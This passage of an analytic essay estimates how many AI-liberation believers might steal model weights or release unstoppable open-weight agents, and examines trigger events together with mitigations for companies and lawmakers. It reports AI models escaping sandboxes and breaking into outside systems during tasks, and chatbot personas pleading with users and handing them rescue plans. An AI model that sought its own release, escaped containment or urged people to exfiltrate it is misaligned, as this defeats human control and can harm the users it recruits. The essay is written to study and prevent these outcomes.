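| Share who favour releasing an AI that exists now | 1% | 30% |
| Share of those who would act | 0.01% | 2% |
| **People ready to act** | 0.01 | 39,000 |
| Share with access to a leading model's weights | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| **Expected thefts** | 0.00000001 | 0.78 |
| Share able to set up an open-weight agent | 5% | 50% |
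| **Expected open-weight releases** | 0.0005 | 19,500 |

The low number of holders is about Lopez's later estimate of the size of the Spiral movement, and the high one counts every American adult who thinks AI is developing too slowly. The 30 per cent comes from the survey by Dreksler and colleagues but is applied here without the survey's condition that the AI must be conscious. The rates of action are rounded from the animal-rights and MI5 figures. The remaining values are guesses.

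Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many people want an existing AI released. Multiplying the first two rows gives between 100 and almost 2 million people, a factor of nearly 20,000, while the high and low rates of action differ by a factor of 200. A cheap survey could narrow the first range by asking people whether they want anyone to release a system that exists today.

The table's highest values are probably too high, because nobody is publicly known to have given up every means of stopping an agent because of one of these convictions. Suppose the public would hear of only one such release in a hundred. If there had been 300, we would expect to know of three, and the chance of knowing of none would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The true number is therefore probably below 300, which is at least 65 times smaller than the table's high figure. Dividing the expected thefts by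 65 too reduces them from 0.78 to about 0.012, or one chance in 80. This comparison is rough, because capable open-weight agents are only a few years old and a believer may think only the best models are worth freeing.

The formula also treats belief and access as unrelated, although people who hope AI will inherit the future have an obvious reason to work at an AI company. We can instead start with the people who have access. Suppose 1,000 people can copy the weights of a leading model, and 5 to 10 per cent of them welcome or accept succession, the share Critch recalled. If the shares who favour release and act on it are the same as before, the expected number of thefts is between 0.00005 and 0.6. The high estimate is almost the same as in the table, but the low one is 5,000 times larger.

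Access is the factor companies can change most directly. If a company cut the number of people who can copy its weights from 1,000 to 100, and the share of believers among them stayed the same, the expected number of thefts would fall by 90%. Nobody can restrict access to weights that are already public.

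## Events that could move believers to act

The estimate of future thefts and releases assumes that believers act at a steady rate, but a single event could change that rate. A triggering event is one after which a person begins to act on a conviction they already held. For example, someone who once told a pollster that a conscious AI should be free might come to think that a particular model is in danger and that nobody else will help it.

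### Four questions to ask about an event

Sociologists use the term "moral shock" for an event that upsets people so much that they join a cause without knowing anyone in it. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen developed the idea in the 1990s by comparing animal-rights and anti-nuclear protesters. According to Wrenn's *Shocked or Satiated?*, they thought shocks could especially help movements that recruit few people through friends. A movement of people who believe a chatbot is captive fits this description, because most of them meet the chatbot alone. The sociologist Deborah Gould adds that a shock can also radicalise people who are already active (summarised in WordDisk's *Moral shock*). But in her own research on vegan activists, Wrenn found that violent images traumatised veteran activists instead of motivating them.

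*The Radicalization Puzzle* (Hafez and Mullins, 2015), a study of Islamist extremists in Western countries, concludes that grievances, personal networks, ideologies and a supportive environment combine to produce violence. *Triggerfactoren in het radicaliseringsproces* (Feddes, Nickolson and Doosje, 2016) points out that people also differ in what they are looking for, such as justice, meaning, identity or excitement. Someone who wants justice would presumably respond to news that a model suffers, while someone who wants excitement might respond more to news that releasing an agent has become easy.

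Together, these findings suggest four questions about any candidate event:

- Does it make AI seem wronged or endangered?
- Does it make lawful ways of helping seem closed?
- Does it make some act seem feasible?
- Does it supply a leader or companions?

An event has the most effect on people for whom it supplies whatever was missing. Suppose a believer has a 90 per cent chance of thinking AI is wronged, a 50 per cent chance of thinking lawful routes are closed, a 1 per cent chance of finding an act feasible and a 30 per cent chance of having encouragement. If acting required all four, and they were independent, the chance of an act would be

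0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00135

or about one in 740. Another outrage could raise this by a ninth at most, because the person is almost certainly outraged already. An easy method that raised feasibility to 50 per cent would multiply it by 50. Real people don't need all four conditions, of course. James could have campaigned lawfully for ChatGPT, but he bought a computer.

| Event | AI seems wronged or endangered | Lawful routes seem closed | Act seems feasible | Leader or companions | Conviction most affected |
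|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | slightly | no | no | no | accelerationism |
| Permanent ban | yes | yes | no | perhaps | accelerationism, successionism |
| Law denying AI rights | yes | partly | no | no | devotion, successionism |
| Finding that a model may suffer | yes | no | no | perhaps | devotion, successionism |
| Deletion of a model | yes | partly | no | yes | devotion |
| Direct plea | yes | often | often, wrongly | yes | devotion |
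| Models enter outside systems | perhaps | no | slightly | no | devotion, successionism |
| Self-supporting open-weight model | no | no | yes | no | all three |
| Prophet's date, or its failure | perhaps | no | no | yes | devotion |
| Prosecution of a releaser | yes | partly | less than before | yes | devotion, accelerationism |

"Devotion" here includes people who are attached to a persona without worshipping it.

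### A pause or a ban on development

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. In August it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

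No accelerationist is publicly known to have done anything for an AI system in response to these slowdowns. Under the test, a likely reason is that the companies slowed down by choice, so developers remained as free as effective accelerationists want them to be, and the work soon resumed or was due to resume. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown also disagree less than their slogans suggest. In August, the blogger thezvi discussed an open letter that asked for the means to slow AI down later, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He thinks most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, and mainly want to avoid a sudden explosion in its abilities. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

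Anthropic's delay should also make theft harder. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay's main purposes were to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment. An employee angry about the delay would therefore find the weights better protected by the end of it.

A permanent ban, by contrast, would close some of the lawful outlets that keep accelerationists busy. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. If the bill became law, nobody could lawfully found or invest in an American company that aimed to build superintelligence.

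The closest precedent is probably the release of the encryption program PGP. In 1991 the US Senate was considering a measure that urged makers of communications equipment to let the government read private messages. The programmer Phil Zimmermann feared that strong encryption would soon be illegal, so he gave PGP away, and copies spread abroad within days. Someone with the weights of a strong model might likewise publish them before a ban took effect. But Zimmermann had written PGP himself, and he gave people a tool that they controlled. People who downloaded published weights would also control the model, so publishing them wouldn't free an agent by itself.

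Legislators could weaken this trigger by leaving most AI work legal, so that accelerationists could still build companies. A long gap between announcing a ban and enforcing it gives people time to copy model weights, so rules about who may copy them should come before the ban.

### A law that denies AI any rights

By June 2026, at least nine American state legislatures had introduced or passed laws that deny AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2. Tennessee's governor signed one in April (AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026)). In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed another, which would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (Josh James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't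 considered a 'person'* (2026)).

These laws would offend people who think an AI is a captive, and successionists like Sutton who compare AIs to children. Effective accelerationists might hardly notice, since the laws don't stop developers from building AI. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentioned people who try to marry AI companions (Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*). His comments may hurt people who love a chatbot more than the law does, since the law doesn't take away anything the chatbot had.

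Opponents of the bills have so far responded with arguments. One writer has analysed the bills in a series of posts that includes *Ohio House Bill 469*, and The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and too categorical. Nobody is publicly known to have released an agent or stolen a model because of this legislation.

A 1986 court ruling suggests what might happen if believers were better organised. In *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law that let police arrest gay men for having sex at home. Gould argues in *Moving Politics* that the ruling persuaded many lesbians and gay men that patient lobbying had failed, and prepared them for the angrier protests of ACT UP, an AIDS campaign founded the following March. Its members blocked streets and occupied offices. But they were defending themselves and their dying friends, and they already had newspapers, clubs and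 community groups. People who want rights for AI are much less organised, and they are acting for something that may feel nothing. ACT UP also relied mainly on civil disobedience meant to attract public attention, whereas releasing an AI agent secretly requires avoiding it.

The Regulatory Review argues that each of these laws closes the question of AI personhood permanently. Legislatures can repeal laws, so this isn't strictly true, but believers will react to how the laws look to them. Legislators could add a duty to reconsider the question every few years in light of new research. This would give campaigners something to work towards without giving any AI a right in the meantime. It could also disappoint them repeatedly, particularly if legislators follow *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which argues that even a conscious AI of the present kind wouldn't have the sort of consciousness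 needed for personhood. On that view, no finding about consciousness in such systems would change the law.

### A credible finding that a model may suffer

Most people who would free a conscious AI doubt that one exists, so a credible finding that one does could make their support unconditional. In the Sentience Institute's 2024 survey, 17 per cent of American adults thought sentient AIs already existed. If a third of them favour freedom for such systems, as in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, about 6 per cent of adults both believe sentient AIs exist and want them freed. If a finding convinced half of all adults, that share would rise to about 17 per cent at the same rate of support. Some successionists would respond too, because they want a worthy successor to be conscious, among other things, but accelerationists have no particular reason to.

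Anthropic has come closest to making such a statement. In its published guidance for Claude, the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, which Business Standard described in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban took effect on 12 November and applies only in extreme cases. No AI-rights group is publicly known to have treated it as a reason to act. A company that admits it doesn't know and promises to be careful gives people some cause for worry, but it also tells them that somebody is already looking after the model.

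Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks this kind of caution is dangerous. In September he argued in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs are "internally hollow" and that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to believe it may be conscious and deserve rights. He thinks a highly capable system that believed this might be impossible to control. In December he said that Microsoft wouldn't adopt comparable measures while he was in his post (EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026)). His argument is about the model's behaviour, but it also applies to people who might help the model, because a model trained to think it might have interests could plead for those interests more persuasively. The argument has less force against the October ban, which restricts users and doesn't depend on what Claude believes,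 so a company can protect a model this way without teaching it to expect protection.

Animal activists have had much better evidence of suffering. In May 1984 members of the Animal Liberation Front broke into a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania where researchers were inflicting head injuries on baboons. They took about 60 hours of the researchers' videotapes but no animals. PETA turned the tapes into a short film, protesters occupied government offices in July 1985, and the government suspended the laboratory's funding. In another raid, in spring 1985, activists removed more than 400 animals from the University of California, Riverside. So evidence of suffering led some people to protest lawfully or disobey openly, while others went on to take animals from laboratories.

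The comparison with AI is imperfect. Anyone could see the injuries on the tapes, but a finding about a model would probably be an estimate that people dispute. Activists who took a monkey removed it from the laboratory, whereas copying a model leaves the original running where it was. An insider who believed a model was suffering might achieve more by leaking evidence of how the company treats it, like the Pennsylvania raiders. Such a leak could be illegal even if it didn't give anyone the weights.

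Lawful channels for these concerns are growing. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026), a newsletter, describes a funding round by Longview Philanthropy for research on possible AI sentience. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* (2026) reports talks on the subject at several conferences, including one by Derek Shiller, who has defended replacing humanity with artificial creatures. Such channels probably suit researchers better than lonely users. One of Longview's three programmes is for scholars with the highest degree in their field, and none of the three could help someone who thinks an AI friend will disappear within days. A company could add a public address for welfare complaints and publish what it did about them. But if it never changed anything in response, it would only create a record of lawful requests that failed.

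### The deletion of a model

The retirement of GPT-4o is the best test so far of how believers respond to losing a model. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. About 0.1 per cent of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Some of them saw the retirement as a serious wrong. According to the petition *Open Source GPT-4o*, many experienced it as an "amputation".

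The #keep4o community called the decision to retire GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust" and demanded access to the model, an apology and the release of its text-only weights. A second petition, *Save GPT-4o*, asked for the weights under a non-commercial research licence and argued that OpenAI had understated demand by switching users to newer models automatically. By the day after the retirement, the first petition had 1,234 signatures (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*), or about 1.2 per cent of the estimated daily users if all the signatories were among them.

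If OpenAI had granted the request for GPT-4o's weights, it would have lost control of the model more completely than if one person had stolen a copy and kept it at home. But the campaigners were asking OpenAI for permission. Some users also tried to rebuild GPT-4o on their own computers. They used OpenAI's paid API, which still offered the model, to generate answers for training another model. The result might sound like GPT-4o, but it would contain none of its weights. A petition update called *999* declared, "What they deprecated, we now distribute," and announced guides for home assistants, though the guides weren't finished yet.

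Nobody is publicly known to have tried to steal the weights. Protest seemed worth trying to the campaigners because OpenAI had given way in August 2025. They also had no access to the weights, and imitations of the model gave them something else to do. The retirement seems to have weakened the wider movement too, by ending the model's appeals for help. Activity among the Spiral accounts fell sharply afterwards.

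Believers might react differently if a company announced that it would erase the only copies of a model's weights. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users lost access, but OpenAI didn't say it would destroy the weights. Permanent erasure would set a deadline, after which no campaign could bring the model back. This would have the most effect on an employee who was attached to the model and could copy it. Companies can avoid setting such a deadline by keeping old weights in secure storage, as Anthropic promised in November 2025 to do for all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storage costs little, but the weights could still be stolen. Some believers may also think that a model that is stored but never run is still imprisoned.

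### A direct plea from an AI

A chatbot's plea can satisfy all four parts of the test by itself. The chatbot describes its suffering and may present the company as its jailer. It can also offer instructions and act as a companion who approves of the plan. This makes such pleas the most effective trigger on record for rescue attempts. Three customers attempted a rescue, and each had an unworkable plan from a chatbot.

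Even so, few people who receive a plea attempt a rescue. If about 10,000 people had a Spiral persona, as Lopez estimated, the three known attempts amount to about one for every 3,300 people. This comparison is rough because the three who made the attempts may not have been among those 10,000, and others may have tried in private.

Some people respond by looking for lawful help. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) describes how Michael Samadi, an entrepreneur, founded the United Foundation of AI Rights in December 2024 after conversations with a ChatGPT persona he called Maya. In *We were asked to represent a sentient AI* (Cripps, 2026), a British law firm says it was contacted by someone who claimed to act for a sentient AI and wanted lawyers to defend it against its creator. The firm had attracted the enquiry with an article that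 discussed the rights of sentient machines as a hypothetical, and says the case isn't isolated. An AI can't be a client under English law, but a lawyer who explains this politely and suggests whom else to approach might keep such a person within the law.

Chatbots that refuse to play along could stop the problem earlier. From 1 January 2027, New York will prohibit a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). All the known rescuers were adults, so the law wouldn't have covered them. One possible penalty is to shut down the offending chatbot, so a measure against pleas could also cause a beloved persona to be deleted.

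There is some evidence that a model's refusal to go along with a user's beliefs can backfire. A Chinese version of the #keep4o community's press release, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿* (2026), accuses OpenAI of secretly redirecting users to "safety models" and demands an apology. Someone who already thinks a company is silencing a friend can take every colder reply as further proof. Users might object less if the company told them when it changed the model and why.

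A chatbot could also tell a user that a plan won't work without arguing about its own feelings. If ChatGPT had told James that his plan couldn't work, he might have kept his belief but would have had no reason to buy the computer. This wouldn't help with someone who already has a copy of the weights. For customers, it is easiest to establish that the plan is impossible, because that is a fact about file access, while nobody can prove whether the chatbot feels anything.

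### News that models have entered outside systems

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a cybersecurity test. According to thezvi, OpenAI then found that models in training had had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models, and Google confirmed one in September.

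In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which it had told its models they were in a simulation, although a mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company judged that the models had recklessly pursued their assigned tasks and ignored signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. These details suggest that a model that broke into a company was trying to finish its assignment rather than escape, though someone who already thinks AI is a captive may see the incidents as escape attempts.

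A successionist could see the incidents as a reason for or against releasing a model. They show that models can do more by themselves than most people assumed, so a release might seem more likely to succeed. But a system that harms strangers because it misjudged a test doesn't look like a worthy successor. An effective accelerationist would probably worry more about the regulations that followed.

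The public often sides with an escaped animal. In January 1998 two pigs escaped from a slaughterhouse in the English town of Malmesbury and swam across a river. Newspapers named them the Tamworth Two and followed the hunt for about a week. The *Daily Mail* then bought them and sent them to a sanctuary. People sympathized with these two pigs in particular, and most went on eating pork. An AI system that seemed to flee might similarly win sympathy for itself without creating a movement for all AIs. The comparison is limited, though, because the pigs harmed nobody and plainly had a reason to flee.

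The incidents had a clearer effect on the companies. OpenAI slowed its training, and Sanders cited the break-ins when he asked the laboratories to pause. Such events can therefore lead to a pause or a ban, which affects accelerationists more than the break-ins do. Tighter containment also makes it harder for an employee to move a model out of a laboratory. Companies can make a romantic reading less likely by publishing the model's assigned task, instructions and recorded reasoning. But a full technical account also shows what a capable model can break into, which might encourage someone who wants to release one.

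### An open-weight model that can support itself

No AI agent is yet known to have reliably earned enough to cover its own running costs without help. If a freely available model could do this, believers might act even if no AI had been wronged and no law had changed, because freeing an agent would take an afternoon rather than the months of commitment it requires now.

James's episode lasted nine weeks. At the $24.17 a day worked out earlier, running an agent for that long would have cost him about $1,500, and the agent would have stopped soon after he changed his mind and stopped paying. A self-supporting agent would keep running after the person who released it stopped believing, and if that person had thrown away the keys, they could not shut it down. Someone acting on a temporary belief, on a dare or during one bad night could then release an agent that runs for a long time, which only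 a patient believer can do today.

This could happen fairly soon. Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, expects automated AI research to lead to "company in a box" agents that can set up whole businesses. He also says defenders have little time to prepare for open-weight versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. If such models arrive, all three kinds of believer could use them, and so could anyone else.

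A case from May 2013 suggests how quickly ideologues may respond to a new possibility. Cody Wilson, an American law student who opposed gun control, published the files for a pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department told him to take them down. Most of those people probably never printed a gun. A self-supporting agent might attract as many enthusiasts at first, and most of them might also do nothing. But one person would be enough to start an agent that earns money and copies itself, and it could then keep operating without further help, whereas a printed pistol does nothing until somebody uses it.

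Nobody can recall published weights, but hosting firms could require a responsible human for each account and periodically check that this person can still shut the agent down. Strict checks might drive agents towards hosts that accept cryptocurrency and don't vet their customers, where the authorities would find them harder to trace. Developers could also test whether a model can support itself before publishing its weights, while they can still withhold them. Withholding them would give supporters of open models a grievance, but probably a smaller one than if a government seized models that people already had.

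### A prophet's date, or its failure

The best-known study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. The believers expected a flying saucer to rescue them first, and some had left jobs or given away possessions. When neither the saucer nor the flood came, Martin said she had received a message that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided reporters started calling newspapers.

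Festinger concluded that a failed prophecy can make people more eager to spread their belief, because each new convert helps to reassure them. He expected this only when they were deeply convinced, had made sacrifices that were hard to reverse, and had fellow believers around them. In the group he studied, members who waited alone for the predicted flood tended to lose their faith.

The study is weaker than its fame suggests. Several members of the small group were undercover researchers, who may have encouraged the others. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly used archived notes to argue that members had been seeking converts before the predicted date and that most soon gave up the belief. If he is right, movements usually shrink after a failed prediction, and the few members who remain are the ones worth monitoring.

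Martin's followers could do nothing to bring her flying saucer, but believers who expect a machine god on a certain day can try to help it arrive by giving an agent money or copying a model. If the day passes and no god appears, their explanation could also be dangerous. Believing that the company is holding the god prisoner would give them a reason to rescue it, while believing that the god had decided to wait would not. Gavalas's story explained the missing truck in much the same way as the prisoner explanation.

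Theta Noir describes its coming superintelligence as "soon-to-be-born", a prediction that can't fail in this way because it names no day. AI forecasters do give dates, but they usually treat them as estimates to revise, so they don't need to explain away a wrong one. According to thezvi, Hammond calculated that if the pace of releases continued, a new frontier model would appear about every day by January 2027, and immediately questioned whether that made sense.

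Followers may find it easier to leave if outsiders don't humiliate them and they have friends outside the group. Festinger's account and Kelly's both suggest that people struggle to keep a belief after a prophecy fails unless others support them, but a chatbot that agrees with its users can now provide that support at any hour. If a laboratory happened to switch off a group's chosen chatbot the day before the appointed date, followers could say that the laboratory had stopped the prophecy from coming true, rather than accept that it had failed.

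### The prosecution of a first releaser

The trial of someone who had freed an agent would warn others that they could be punished, but it would also give the cause a named hero and a date on which supporters could gather. People attached to a captive AI might see the defendant as a rescuer. Some accelerationists might see a programmer on trial merely for using a computer, even if they thought releasing the agent had been foolish.

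Zimmermann became better known when American officials investigated him for exporting encryption without a licence. They dropped the case in 1996 after three years, by which time people around the world were using PGP. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, a programmer, over the downloading of millions of academic articles through a university network. He had earlier written a manifesto urging people with access to such articles to share them. Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before his trial. He remains a hero to supporters of open access, but most of them did something far milder than what prosecutors had accused him of. Academics, for example, honoured him by posting their own papers online for free.

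Both men copied files for the benefit of human readers and users. A freed agent might defraud or injure people before the trial, and its victims' testimony would make it much harder to present the person who released it as a martyr.

In other movements, arrests have also destroyed trust among activists. Starting in December 2005, the FBI broke up a group that had committed a long series of environmental and animal-rights arsons in the American West, with the help of a former member who wore a hidden recorder. Activists elsewhere learned that a friend might be an informer. Fear of informers would do less to deter someone who acted alone to free an agent and confided only in a chatbot, although the chat logs could later be used as evidence.

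Prosecutors are less likely to create a martyr if they base their charges on the theft or the damage and leave out the defendant's beliefs. They might struggle to find a crime if someone released an open-weight agent that had harmed nobody, and a strained charge would arouse more sympathy than a clear one. Prosecutors also need the defendant's help, because whoever released the agent may be the only person who knows where its first copies ran, which accounts it used and which model it was built on. Large sentence reductions for people who come forward quickly would give a frightened or regretful releaser a reason to share this information before the agent had moved on.
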